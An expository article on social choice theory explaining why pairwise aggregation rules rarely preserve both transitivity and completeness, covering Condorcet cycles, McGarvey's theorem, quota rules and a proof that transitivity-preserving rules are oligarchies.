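# Why Combining Individual Rankings Rarely Yields a Transitive and Complete Collective Ranking

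## Relations, aggregation rules and what it means to preserve a property

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgments into a preference or judgment of its own. Its best-known problem concerns rankings. Each member of a committee ranks the same candidates (or budgets, or policies) from best to worst, and the committee needs a procedure that combines these rankings into one. Procedures that compare the candidates two at a time can fail to produce a collective ranking even when every member's own ranking is consistent and complete. The collective comparisons may form a cycle or leave some pair of candidates unranked.

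Roughly, a relation is complete if it ranks every pair of alternatives, and transitive if, whenever it ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it also ranks x at least as high as z. Preserving either property alone is easy. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that, under mild further conditions, a rule that decides pair by pair can preserve both only if it lets one person decide.

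### Relations and rankings

The alternatives, written x, y, z, are the things being compared. A binary relation R on the alternatives is a set of ordered pairs. We write xRy when the pair (x, y) belongs to R, and read it as "x is at least as good as y". If xRy holds and yRx does not, x is strictly better than y, written xPy. If both hold, x and y are equally good, written xIy. P is the strict part of R, and I is the indifference part. If neither xRy nor yRx holds, R has a gap at that pair.

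The definition of P needs some care because R may have gaps, which are pairs x and y for which neither xRy nor yRx holds. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) defines xPy as the absence of yRx. This is equivalent to requiring xRy without yRx when R has no gaps, but if there is a gap at x and y, it makes each strictly better than the other.

A relation R is complete if xRy or yRx (or both) holds for any two distinct alternatives x and y. It is reflexive if xRx holds for every x. Arrow's axiom of comparability covers both conditions because it lets x and y be the same alternative. Keeping them separate is more convenient, since reflexivity never causes difficulty, and the lists of comparisons below omit the pairs (x, x). A relation on x, y and z that contains only "y over z" is incomplete because it does not compare x with y or z.

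A relation is transitive if xRy and yRz imply xRz. Reflexive relations that are complete and transitive are weak orders, or rankings from best to worst that allow ties. A weak order without ties is a linear order, and "xyz" is short for the linear order with x first, y second and z third. Three alternatives can be ranked in thirteen weak orders, six of which are linear.

Transitivity is a demanding condition because it requires indifference to be transitive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first to the last. Quasi-transitivity is a weaker condition that allows such preferences. It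 requires only the strict part of the relation to be transitive: xPy and yPz imply xPz. Acyclicity is weaker still and forbids only a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point.

Bossert and Suzumura (2009) note in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* that transitivity implies quasi-transitivity, which in turn implies acyclicity. If R is transitive, then xPy and yPz imply xRz. If zRx also held, it would combine with xRy to give zRy, which contradicts yPz. So xPz holds, and strict preference is transitive. The first member of any chain of strict preferences is therefore strictly preferred to the last, so the last cannot be strictly preferred to the first.

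Neither converse holds, even among complete relations. There are 27 complete relations on three alternatives, because each of the three pairs can be ranked in either order or tied. They divide as follows.

| Example | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Acyclic | How many of the 27 behave this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y, x over z, y level with z | yes | yes | yes | 13 |
| x over z, x level with y, y level with z | no | yes | yes | 6 |
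| x over y, y over z, x level with z | no | no | yes | 6 |
| x over y, y over z, z over x | no | no | no | 2 |

For complete relations, the three properties differ only when there are ties. Without ties, if xPy and yPz, then either xPz or zPx, and zPx would create a cycle. So any failure of transitivity in such a relation is a cycle.

### Rules, and what a rule preserves

A profile lists one relation for each person. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective relation to every profile in its domain, the set of profiles it applies to. The domain is unrestricted if it includes every combination of rankings, and its size then grows quickly with the number of people and alternatives. Three alternatives have 13 possible weak orders, so three people already give 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

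Arrow wanted the collective relation to "reflect rational choice-making", by which he meant that it should satisfy the same two axioms as the individual relations, comparability and transitivity. He built this requirement into his definition of a social welfare function, which always returns an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) follows the newer practice of listing the requirement as a separate condition, so that one can ask what happens without it.

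*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) lets the property vary. It treats each person's relation as a directed graph, with the alternatives as points and an arrow from x to y wherever xRy holds. A rule is collectively rational for a property if the collective graph has the property whenever all the individual graphs have it. Arrow's demand is the special case in which the property is "reflexive, transitive and complete". An earlier version of the work, *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2014), points out that "collective rationality" refers to logical consistency in the theory of judgment aggregation, where people vote on logically connected statements. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) also applies the term to estimates of numerical quantities. The group's estimates must satisfy any constraint that all the individual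 estimates satisfy, such as an equation linking three economic variables.

Considering each property separately lets us ask which rules preserve transitivity, which preserve completeness, and what we must give up to have both.

The definition constrains a rule only on profiles in which every person's relation has the property. Preserving "transitive and complete" therefore concerns only profiles of weak orders, while preserving transitivity concerns all profiles of transitive relations, including incomplete ones. A rule that preserves each property separately must preserve the combination. The converse fails, since a rule might turn every profile of weak orders into a weak order and still produce an intransitive relation when some people's transitive relations are incomplete.

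### Conditions on rules

A rule that ignores the profile and always returns the linear order xyz trivially preserves transitivity and completeness. Asking whether a rule preserves a property is therefore only worthwhile for rules that respond reasonably to people's relations, and a few conditions define what this means. We say that a person accepts a comparison if it belongs to that person's relation.

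Unanimity requires the collective relation to include every comparison that everyone accepts, and groundedness requires it to exclude every comparison that nobody accepts. Together, they require the collective relation to contain the intersection of the individual relations and lie inside their union. They also imply the weak Pareto condition familiar from economics. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, then everyone accepts xRy and nobody accepts yRx, so the collective relation includes xRy but not yRx, and the group strictly prefers x to y.

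Pairwise independence requires that the collective comparison of x and y depend only on how individuals compare x and y. Suppose two people have the rankings xyz and yzx in one profile, and yxz and zxy in another. The profiles differ only in the position of y. In both, the first person puts x over z and the second puts z over x, so a pairwise independent rule must compare x and z the same way in both. This is how modern expositions state Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

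Endriss and Grandi use a stronger condition, edge independence, under which whether xRy holds collectively depends only on who accepts xRy. They describe Arrow's condition as the same as theirs. This is true for linear orders, because anyone who does not accept xRy accepts yRx, so knowing who accepts one comparison tells us who accepts the other. The two conditions differ once ties are possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem treats equating them as a mistake. Its example is a reform T of a tried status quo S. A cautious group might want to rank T strictly above S when everyone strictly prefers T, and S strictly above T when everyone finds them equally good. Pairwise independence permits this because individuals compare T and S differently in the two cases. But everyone accepts "T is at least as good as S" in both cases, so edge independence requires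 the group to accept it in both or in neither. The difference is small in practice, but a theorem that assumes edge independence covers fewer rules than one that assumes only pairwise independence.

The last two conditions concern equal treatment. Anonymity requires the collective relation to stay the same if people swap their individual relations among themselves. Neutrality is a similar requirement for the things being compared. In voting theory, it often means that renaming the alternatives in every ranking renames them in the result and changes nothing else. Endriss and Grandi define it for comparisons instead. If exactly the same people accept xRy as accept zRw, the collective relation must include both or neither.

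Anonymity is hard to object to, at least among equals, but neutrality is more contestable than it looks. The encyclopedia's entry describes two reforms, each starting from a different status quo. One takes a little from a rich Peter to give to a poor Paul, and the other takes from a poor Peter to give to a rich Paul. If each man cares only about his own share, Paul favours both reforms and Peter opposes both, so a neutral rule must treat the two reforms alike. Independence does not require this, because it does not link the collective ranking of one pair to that of another.

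### Two easy cases

For some properties, these conditions are enough to guarantee preservation. Every unanimous rule preserves reflexivity, because if everyone accepts xRx, the collective relation must contain it too. Every neutral rule preserves symmetry, the property that xRy implies yRx, as in "x belongs in the same category as y". If all individual relations are symmetric, exactly the same people accept xRy as accept yRx, so by neutrality the collective relation contains both or neither.

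Both proofs work because the property links comparisons that have the same supporters. Reflexivity concerns a single comparison, and symmetry concerns two that the same people accept. But transitivity links three comparisons, xRy, yRz and xRz, and a different group of people may accept each one. Completeness links xRy with yRx, and when people disagree about x and y, most of those who accept one reject the other.

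### Two rankings and four rules

An example with two people shows the difficulty. Suppose the first ranks the alternatives xyz and the second ranks them yzx. The first accepts "x over y", "y over z" and "x over z", while the second accepts "y over z", "z over x" and "y over x".

The most cautious rule returns the intersection of the two relations, which contains only "y over z". This collective relation is trivially transitive, because there is no second comparison to chain with the first. It is also far from complete, because it doesn't compare x with either y or z. The intersection is transitive for any number of people with transitive relations. If everyone accepts xRy and yRz, then by transitivity everyone accepts xRz, so xRz is in the intersection too.

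The most permissive rule returns the union, which contains every comparison that either person accepts. It relates x and y in both directions, as well as x and z, and still places y over z. The union is complete because one person's complete relation is enough to cover every pair. But it is not transitive. It contains z over x (from the second person) and x over y (from the first), so transitivity requires z over y, which neither person accepts.

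The intersection and the union each contain exactly one strict preference, y over z. Where the individuals disagree about a pair, the intersection leaves it unranked and the union records a tie. The union therefore has one strict preference and two ties, as in the second row of the earlier table, so it is quasi-transitive but not transitive.

Adding the missing comparison, z to y, turns the union into a weak order in which all three alternatives are tied. But nobody accepted that comparison, so the repair violates groundedness, and it also removes the one strict preference that the two people shared. Repairing the intersection seems more promising. Five weak orders place y strictly above z, and any of them would fill the gaps. The order yxz is a reasonable compromise, since it agrees with the second person on x and y and with the first on x and z. A good collective ranking therefore exists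 for this profile. The difficulty arises when a single rule must produce such a ranking for every profile and settle each pair independently of the others.

A rule that always returns the first person's relation meets that demand. The result here is xyz, and on any profile the result has every property that the first person's relation has. The rule is also unanimous, grounded, edge independent and neutral. It breaks only one of the conditions above, anonymity, because only the first person's relation affects the result.

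Majority rule includes a comparison when more than half of the people accept it, so its result contains the intersection and is contained in the union. With two people, "more than half" means both, so on this profile majority rule gives the intersection, including its gaps. There are no gaps when the number of people is odd and everyone has a complete relation. Each person then accepts xRy or yRx, so the two comparisons together receive at least as many acceptances as there are people. Since an odd number cannot split into two equal halves, at least one of the comparisons has a majority. The result may still not be transitive, because majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

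The union, majority rule and the intersection are all quota rules, which fix how many people must accept a comparison, from one person up to all of them. Endriss and Grandi show that a rule is anonymous, edge independent and monotonic exactly when it is a quota rule, where each comparison may have its own quota. Monotonic means that extra support for a comparison never removes it. A high quota leaves pairs of alternatives unranked when people disagree about them, while a low quota admits comparisons from different people that may together violate transitivity. With at least three alternatives and at least three people, the four rules compare as follows.

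| Rule | A comparison is in the collective relation if | Preserves transitivity | Preserves completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | everyone accepts it | yes | no |
| Union | at least one person accepts it | no | yes |
| Majority, odd number of voters | more than half accept it | no | yes |
| Copying one person | that person accepts it | yes | yes |

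## How majority voting turns consistent rankings into a cycle

Majority rule can produce an intransitive collective relation with only three voters. Suppose they rank three alternatives, from best to worst, as xyz, yzx and zxy. The first and third voters prefer x to y, the first and second prefer y to z, and the second and third prefer z to x. Each of these preferences has a two-to-one majority, so the collective relation runs from x to y to z and back to x. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who described such cycles in a 1785 book.

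Condorcet's own example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, has 60 voters. Of the 23 who put x first, all prefer y to z. Of the 19 who put y first, 17 prefer z to x. (The translation prints a different pair for these 17, but only this one fits Condorcet's totals.) Of the 18 who put z first, 10 prefer x to y. The majorities therefore form a cycle, with x beating y by 33 to 27, y beating z by 42 to 18, and z beating x by 35 to 25, even though each exceeds the 31 votes needed.

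| Comparison | Three voters | Condorcet's 60 voters |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 2 to 1 | 33 to 27 |
| y over z | 2 to 1 | 42 to 18 |
| z over x | 2 to 1 | 35 to 25 |

A few pages before the cyclic example, as Barnett shows, Condorcet had used the same first choices with different second choices. In that earlier example, z beats y by 41 to 19, z beats x by 37 to 23, and y beats x by 35 to 25, so the collective ranking is zyx. First choices alone therefore don't determine whether the majorities are consistent.

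The example then attracted little attention for nearly 150 years, until the economist Duncan Black and Arrow revived it, according to Barbaro and Kurella (2025) in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in survey data on 253 elections.

### Why consistent voters can produce a cycle

Every voter in these examples has consistent preferences. The collective ranking is inconsistent because a different majority supports each comparison. Any two majorities of the same electorate must share at least one member, since each contains more than half of the voters. But Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that the people who belong to both may themselves be a minority.

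Suppose one majority prefers x to y and another prefers y to z. Anyone in both majorities must, by transitivity, prefer x to z. Someone in only one of them can rank x and z either way. For example, a voter who puts both x and z over y can hold either xzy or zxy. In the three-voter profile, only the first voter is in both majorities. The other two put z over x, so a majority prefers z to x.

Two groups of p and q people, out of n, share at least p + q − n members. In Condorcet's example, 33 of 60 people prefer x to y and 42 prefer y to z, so at least 33 + 42 − 60 = 15 belong to both majorities. In fact 23 people do, all with the ranking xyz. Two others also prefer x to z, but the remaining 35 people prefer z to x and outvote these 25.

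Two majorities can have as few as one voter in common. Suppose that of 101 voters, one has the ranking xyz, 50 have zxy and 50 have yzx. Then x beats y by 51 to 50, and y beats z by 51 to 50, but z beats x by 100 to 1. If the group inferred "x over z" from its first two decisions, it would adopt a preference that only one member holds.

In a three-way cycle, at least one of the majorities is no larger than two-thirds. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) notes that any linear order of x, y and z agrees with either one or two of the cycle's three comparisons. An order that agreed with all three would itself be a cycle, and one that rejected all three would be the opposite cycle. So n voters give the three comparisons at most 2n votes between them, an average of at most two-thirds of the voters per comparison. The three-voter example reaches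 this limit, while Condorcet's 60 voters give 33 + 42 + 35 = 110 votes out of a possible 120. Requiring a majority of more than two-thirds would therefore rule out three-way cycles, though it would also leave more pairs undecided.

### Longer cycles contain shorter ones

With more than three alternatives, a cycle can include four or more of them. If there are no ties, checking for three-way cycles is enough, because a complete relation without ties is transitive exactly when it has no three-way cycle.

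A transitive relation contains no cycle, and in a complete relation without ties, any failure of transitivity is a cycle of three alternatives.

We still need to show that a longer cycle can't exist without a three-way one. In a cycle x₁, x₂, …, xₖ with k of at least four, each alternative beats the next and xₖ beats x₁. The comparison between x₁ and x₃ is a chord of this cycle.

- If x₃ beats x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a three-way cycle.
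- If x₁ beats x₃, then we can leave out x₂ and still have a cycle, with k − 1 members.

In the second case, we repeat the step on the shorter cycle. The length falls by one each time, so the process ends at a three-way cycle.

If the number of voters is odd and each voter has a linear order, checking every set of three alternatives is enough to determine whether the majority preference is transitive. Ten alternatives form 120 such sets. A clear winner can exist even when there is no collective ranking, because one alternative can beat all the others while three of those others form a cycle.

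The proof uses completeness and the absence of ties when it compares x₁ with x₃. Without these assumptions the result is false. Suppose four voters have the rankings wxyz, xyzw, yzwx and zwxy. Then w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, each by three votes to one. But w and y tie two to two, as do x and z, so this four-way cycle contains no three-way cycle.

### Ties as a second obstacle

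Ties also cause transitivity to fail in cases where there is no cycle. Majority rule as defined earlier leaves a pair unranked when voters with linear orders split evenly over it, but simple majority rule, the version Miller describes, treats an even split as a tie. It ranks x at least as high as y whenever at least as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x. One of these two numbers is always at least as large as the other, so simple majority rule gives a complete relation whether the number of voters is odd or even.

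Removing the first voter from the three-voter cycle leaves the rankings zxy and yzx. With two voters, simple majority rule returns the union of their rankings, which is not transitive here for the same reason as in the earlier two-person example. x ties with y and y ties with z, so transitivity requires x to be at least as good as z, but both voters prefer z to x.

With two voters who have linear orders, the collective relation can fail to be transitive only when there are ties. One alternative beats another only if both voters prefer it, so the strict part of the collective relation is the intersection of two transitive relations. The strict part is therefore transitive, which makes the collective relation quasi-transitive.

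Four voters can also break quasi-transitivity. If a second person with the ranking xyz joins the three-voter cycle, x beats y and y beats z, each by three to one, but x and z split the voters two to two. Treating the equal split as a missing ranking instead of a tie would not restore transitivity, which requires x to be ranked over z. It would in the two-voter example, but only because the collective relation would then contain nothing except "z over x".

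A tie-breaking rule doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose the committee's chair has a casting vote, which Miller notes departs from anonymity. In the two-voter committee, every disagreement is a tie, so the collective ranking is the same as the chair's. In the four-voter committee, a chair who prefers z to x would break the tie in favour of z and complete the cycle.

### McGarvey's theorem

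These examples show that majority rule can produce intransitive relations. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved more generally that any pattern of pairwise wins and ties among finitely many alternatives, however inconsistent, is the majority relation of some profile of linear orders.

The proof builds the profile from pairs of voters, which Erdös and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, call couples. Suppose a is to beat b, and list the remaining alternatives in any order as c₁, c₂, …, cₖ. The couple has these two rankings, from best to worst:

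- a, b, c₁, c₂, …, cₖ
- cₖ, …, c₂, c₁, a, b

Both voters rank a above b, but they disagree on every other pair of alternatives. The first ranks a and b above all the remaining alternatives, the second ranks them below, and the two rank the remaining alternatives in opposite orders. Together, the two voters therefore add two votes to a's lead over b and don't affect the result for any other pair.

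A profile with one such couple for every win in the pattern reproduces the whole pattern under majority voting. For each win, one couple supports the intended winner and all the others split evenly between the two alternatives, so the winner leads by two votes. Where the pattern has a tie, every couple splits evenly, so the vote is tied too.

Applied to the three-way cycle, the construction gives six voters:

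| Intended win | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| x beats y | xyz | zxy |
| y beats z | yzx | xyz |
| z beats x | zxy | yzx |

These are the three rankings of the original cycle, each held by two people. The proof doesn't depend on the pattern being a cycle, and the same method works for any other pattern.

### How many voters a pattern needs

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m alternatives. If the pattern has no ties, McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each pair, or m(m − 1) voters. With ten alternatives, it uses 90 voters, and every win is by 46 to 44.

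This uses more voters than necessary, because one couple can settle many pairs at once. Let a be one alternative, and let B be the set of alternatives that a is to beat. One voter ranks a first, then B, then the rest. The other ranks the rest in reverse order, then a, then B in reverse order. They agree that a is better than everything in B and disagree about every other pair. One couple for each alternative is enough, so 2m voters can produce any pattern on m alternatives.

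Richard Stearns improved on this in 1959 by showing that m + 1 voters suffice when m is odd and m + 2 when m is even, as *A Note on the Voting Problem* (Fiol, 2012) reports. If the pattern has no ties, one fewer voter is enough. With an even number of voters, every lead is an even number of votes, so without ties it is at least two, and removing any one voter leaves all the winners unchanged.

Fiol reduced the number of voters further for patterns without ties. The method starts with a set of alternatives on which the pattern is already transitive, since a single voter can reproduce that part. It builds this set by picking the alternative with the most wins, then repeating the step among only the alternatives that alternative beats. Each pick beats at least half of its remaining rivals, so the set contains at least k + 1 alternatives, where k is log₂ m rounded down.

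Fiol then adds the other alternatives two at a time, with two new voters for each pair. Suppose a and b are the new alternatives, and a should beat b. Just over half of the existing voters put b at the top of their rankings and a at the bottom, and the others do the opposite. Now b beats every other alternative by one vote, and a loses to every other alternative by one vote. The two new voters rank the old alternatives in opposite orders, so they don't change the earlier results. By placing a and b at suitable points in these orders, they can reverse only the one-vote leads that differ from the pattern. The total is m − k or m − k + 1 voters, whichever is odd. In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) also quote Fiol's bound for patterns with ties, but the proof covers only patterns without ties.

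In 1964, Erdös and Moser found a better bound for very long lists of alternatives. They used pairs of voters who both rank everything in one group above everything in another, and who can settle several separate pairs of groups at once. For m alternatives, the number of voters they need is at most a constant times m/log m.

A counting argument that Erdös and Moser credit to Stearns shows that no construction can do fundamentally better than this. Each voter has m! possible rankings, so v voters have (m!)ᵛ possible profiles. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs has three possible results, so there are 3 to the power m(m − 1)/2 patterns. Each profile produces only one pattern, so for every pattern to occur, there must be at least as many profiles as patterns. For large m, v must therefore be at least about 0.55 m/ln m.

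Three voters can produce every pattern of majority preferences without ties on up to seven alternatives, but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that five voters can produce all of the roughly 900 million patterns on eleven alternatives, and every pattern formed by adding a twelfth. It also shows that five voters cannot produce some patterns on 22 alternatives. The smallest number of alternatives for which five voters are not enough is still unknown.

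The following table compares the results for patterns without ties. The entry for ten alternatives in the last column combines the results on three and five voters, and the entry for 100 comes from the counting argument, which allows two possible outcomes for each pair.

| Alternatives | Voters in McGarvey's construction | Stearns's bound | Fiol's bound | Voters needed to produce every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
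| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 101 | 95 | at least 11 |

The theorem doesn't require an enormous electorate. A committee of five choosing among a dozen candidates can produce any pattern of majority preferences without ties. If the number of voters is fixed and the list of alternatives is long enough, majority rule can't produce every pattern, but some cycles remain possible as long as there are at least three voters.

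### Completeness without any further structure

Simple majority rule always returns a complete relation. By McGarvey's theorem, if the number of voters is not fixed, every complete relation is the result for some profile of linear orders. (As before, this leaves aside the comparison of each alternative with itself.) Majority rule therefore guarantees a property for electorates of every size only if all complete relations have that property. Complete relations need not be transitive, quasi-transitive or acyclic, and there need not even be an alternative that no other alternative beats. Guaranteeing any of these properties requires restricting the profiles, for example to voters who judge the alternatives by their positions on a common left-to-right scale.

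Condorcet had already counted how many patterns of pairwise results are consistent. Without ties, there are 8 patterns for three candidates, 64 for four and 1,024 for five, of which 6, 24 and 120 are rankings. (The passage that Barnett translates has 8 in place of 6, evidently a slip.) McGarvey's theorem implies that majorities can produce all the remaining 2, 40 and 904. With ten candidates, there are about 35 trillion patterns and only 3.6 million rankings. These counts don't give the probability of a cycle, since some patterns may arise from many more profiles than others, and real voters' rankings tend to resemble one another.

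Kalai's *Social Indeterminacy* (2004) extends McGarvey's theorem from majority rule to a broad class of rules that treat all pairs of alternatives alike and never count extra support against an alternative. Under each of these rules, however the voters divide into two camps, exactly one camp is strong enough to decide a pair. The extension holds if each individual's voting power is small enough. Some such condition is necessary because the class also includes any rule that copies one person's ranking. Under that rule, the camp containing that person always wins, and the collective relation is always transitive.

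## What transitivity forces on a rule that decides pair by pair

Majority rule and the union rule do not preserve transitivity, while the intersection rule and the rule of copying one person do. The latter two are the extreme cases of one family of rules. Each rule in the family has a non-empty group K, and its collective relation includes a comparison exactly when every member of K accepts it. The intersection rule is the case where K contains everyone, and copying one person is the case where K contains only that person. Such a rule is called an oligarchy, and the members of K are its oligarchs. An oligarch can keep a comparison out of the collective relation by rejecting it, but needs the agreement of all the other oligarchs to put one in.

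Endriss and Grandi prove that if there are at least three alternatives and finitely many people, every unanimous, grounded and edge-independent rule that preserves transitivity is an oligarchy. (As before, this leaves aside the comparison of each alternative with itself.) The collective relation need not be complete, so the theorem holds however many pairs the rule leaves unranked.

### Winning coalitions

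Suppose persons 1 and 4 accept "x over y" and nobody else does. An edge-independent rule must give the same answer about "x over y" on every such profile, whatever people think of z. If the answer is yes, we say the coalition {1, 4} wins for x over y. A list of winning coalitions for each comparison therefore describes the whole rule. With three alternatives, there are six lists, since "x over y" and "y over x" are separate comparisons.

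Unanimity puts the coalition of everyone on every list, and groundedness keeps the empty coalition off. So far, nothing connects one list with another, so a rule might require four votes for x over y, the consent of person 2 for y over x, and a simple majority for everything else.

With two people, this leaves 2¹² = 4,096 rules, because each of the coalitions {1} and {2} may be on or off each of the six lists. With five people, there are 30 coalitions and about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ rules. By the theorem, only 3 of the two-person rules and 31 of the five-person rules preserve transitivity, one for each non-empty group that could serve as K.

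The proof uses the same argument three times. It constructs a profile of linear orders on which the collective relation must include two comparisons that chain together, such as x over y and y over z. Transitivity then requires x over z, so the individuals who rank x over z must form a winning coalition. Everyone ranks any alternatives beyond these three at the bottom, in the same order.

### How a win for one comparison spreads to the others

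Let C be a coalition that wins for x over y. Suppose the members of C report xyz and everyone else reports yzx. Exactly the members of C accept x over y, so the collective relation includes it. Everyone accepts y over z, so by unanimity the collective relation includes that too. Transitivity then requires x over z. Only the members of C accept x over z, so C wins for x over z.

A second profile replaces the upper alternative instead of the lower one. The members of C now report zxy, and everyone else again reports yzx. Everyone puts z over x, and exactly the members of C put x over y, so the collective ranking does both, and transitivity requires it to put z over y. Only the members of C put z over y, so C wins for z over y.

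Alternating between these two replacements leads through all six comparisons and back to the start:

| C wins for | Members of C report | Everyone else reports | Everyone accepts | So C also wins for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | xyz | yzx | y over z | x over z |
| x over z | yxz | zyx | y over x | y over z |
| y over z | yzx | zxy | z over x | y over x |
| y over x | zyx | xzy | z over y | z over x |
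| z over x | zxy | xyz | x over y | z over y |
| z over y | xzy | yxz | x over z | x over y |

All six comparisons therefore have the same winning coalitions. With a fourth alternative w, a single profile is enough to show that a coalition also wins for a pair that shares no alternative with the original one. In a talk on their work, Endriss and Grandi take a coalition C that wins for x over y and have its members report wxyz while everyone else reports yzwx. The rule accepts w over x and y over z by unanimity, and x over y because C wins that comparison. Transitivity then requires w over z, which only the members of C accept.

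This result is often called the contagion lemma. Cato calls it the field expansion lemma and observes that most proofs of Arrow's theorem begin with it. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* gives a similar six-step scheme for a coalition of one person. These versions usually concern strict preference. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that the lemma then needs only quasi-transitivity, so allowing intransitive indifference does not stop the spread.

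Endriss and Grandi call it the neutrality lemma, because neutrality in their sense means using a single list for all comparisons. Independence alone lets a group treat the two reforms in the example of Peter and Paul differently. But if the group must also respect unanimity and produce a transitive relation on every profile, it has to treat them alike. For the same reason, it cannot protect a status quo by requiring more votes to rank a reform above it than below it.

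The lemma requires at least three alternatives. Endriss and Grandi give a counterexample with only x and y, in which the rule includes x over y whenever person 1 accepts it and y over x whenever person 2 does. This rule is unanimous, grounded and edge independent, but the two comparisons have different winning coalitions. Transitivity does not force the coalitions to match because there is no third alternative to link the comparisons.

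### The shared members of two winning coalitions

Let C₁ and C₂ be two winning coalitions. The same coalitions win for every pair of alternatives, so we can use C₁ to obtain x over y and C₂ to obtain y over z. In the following profile, both happen while as few individuals as possible rank x over z.

| People | Ranking | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both C₁ and C₂ | xyz | accept | accept | accept |
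| Only in C₁ | zxy | accept | reject | reject |
| Only in C₂ | yzx | reject | accept | reject |
| In neither | zyx | reject | reject | reject |

Suppose C₁ and C₂ are winning coalitions, exactly the members of C₁ accept x over y, and exactly the members of C₂ accept y over z. The collective relation then includes both comparisons, so by transitivity it must also include x over z. Only the people in both coalitions accept x over z, so the intersection of C₁ and C₂ must also be a winning coalition.

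The rankings xyz, zxy and yzx are those of Condorcet's cycle, now held by coalitions instead of single voters. The fourth row is empty whenever everyone belongs to at least one of the two coalitions. The profile shows that for any rule that decides pair by pair, not just majority rule, transitivity requires the overlap of two winning coalitions to be strong enough to win.

Arrow's proof also relies on this pattern. As *Arrow's impossibility result* presents it, the proof takes a smallest possible decisive group, separates one member from the rest, and assigns the three rankings of the voting paradox to that member, the rest of the group and the people outside it. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show that any rule that always returns a complete relation and meets Arrow's remaining conditions must, on some profile,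 produce a preference cycle through all the alternatives.

### Adding members to a winning coalition

Transitivity guarantees that a winning coalition still wins when more people join it. This is not one of the assumptions, and without transitivity an edge-independent rule could count extra support against a comparison.

Let C₁ be a winning coalition and C₂ a larger one that contains it. Suppose the members of C₁ report xyz, the other members of C₂ report xzy, and everyone else reports zxy. Everyone accepts x over y, so the collective relation includes x over y by unanimity. Exactly the members of C₁ accept y over z, and C₁ wins, so the relation also includes y over z. By transitivity, it must then include x over z. Exactly the members of C₂ accept x over z, so C₂ wins.

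One rule that fails this test includes a comparison exactly when an odd number of three people accept it. The rule is unanimous because three is odd, and grounded because zero is even. Suppose the three rankings are xyz, xzy and zxy. All three people accept x over y and only the first accepts y over z, so the group includes both. Two people accept x over z and one accepts z over x, so the group includes only z over x. The collective relation is therefore a cycle.

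### The core group

The winning coalitions now satisfy three conditions. The empty coalition is not winning, the intersection of any two winning coalitions is winning, and any coalition that contains a winning coalition is winning. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties a filter. An ultrafilter is a filter with one more property, which comes from completeness and leads to Arrow's dictator. In *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation*, Eckert and Monjardet trace the use of ultrafilters in social choice theory back to a proof that the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published in 1952.

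A finite group has only finitely many winning coalitions, so we can intersect them one after another. Each intersection is a winning coalition, so the intersection K of all of them also wins. K has at least one member, because the empty coalition does not win. Every winning coalition contains K, and every coalition that contains K wins. The collective relation therefore contains a comparison exactly when all members of K accept it, which is the definition of an oligarchy.

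The converse also holds, so the theorem describes the available rules exactly. An oligarchy returns the intersection of its members' relations, and an intersection of transitive relations is transitive. The rule is unanimous because the oligarchs accept any comparison that everyone accepts, and grounded because somebody accepts every comparison that the oligarchs accept. It is edge independent because whether a comparison is included depends only on who accepts it.

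Unanimity guarantees that the whole group wins, and therefore that some coalition does, and all three steps of the argument use one of these facts. Groundedness only excludes the empty coalition. Dropping groundedness allows exactly one more rule. If the empty coalition wins, every coalition wins, because every coalition contains the empty one, and the rule declares all alternatives equally good on every profile.

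Every profile in the proof consists of linear orders, so a rule must be an oligarchy even if it takes only strict, complete rankings and its output only has to be transitive. Pairwise independence is enough for the theorem on linear orders, but with ties it allows further rules. For example, a group might follow person 1 but let person 2 decide between alternatives that person 1 finds equally good. This rule turns weak orders into weak orders and is pairwise independent, unanimous and grounded. It is not edge independent, because when only person 1 accepts "y over x", the group includes that comparison if person 1 strictly prefers y but not if person 1 is indifferent. On linear orders the rule copies person 1, so the extra freedom is limited to ties.

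Endriss and Grandi stress that the number of people must be finite, although the number of alternatives need not be. With infinitely many people, a rule could include a comparison whenever all but finitely many of them accept it. If all but finitely many accept x over y, and all but finitely many accept y over z, then all but finitely many accept both and therefore x over z. The rule thus preserves transitivity. It also treats everyone alike and has no oligarchs, since no single person's rejection changes the result. Its winning coalitions form a filter, but no person belongs to all of them.

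According to Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, many researchers have weakened Arrow's demands on the collective ranking and found that the decisive coalitions still form a filter. Their examples include Allan Gibbard's oligarchy theorem for quasi-transitive collective preferences and John Weymark's for incomplete ones.

### Testing rules for five voters

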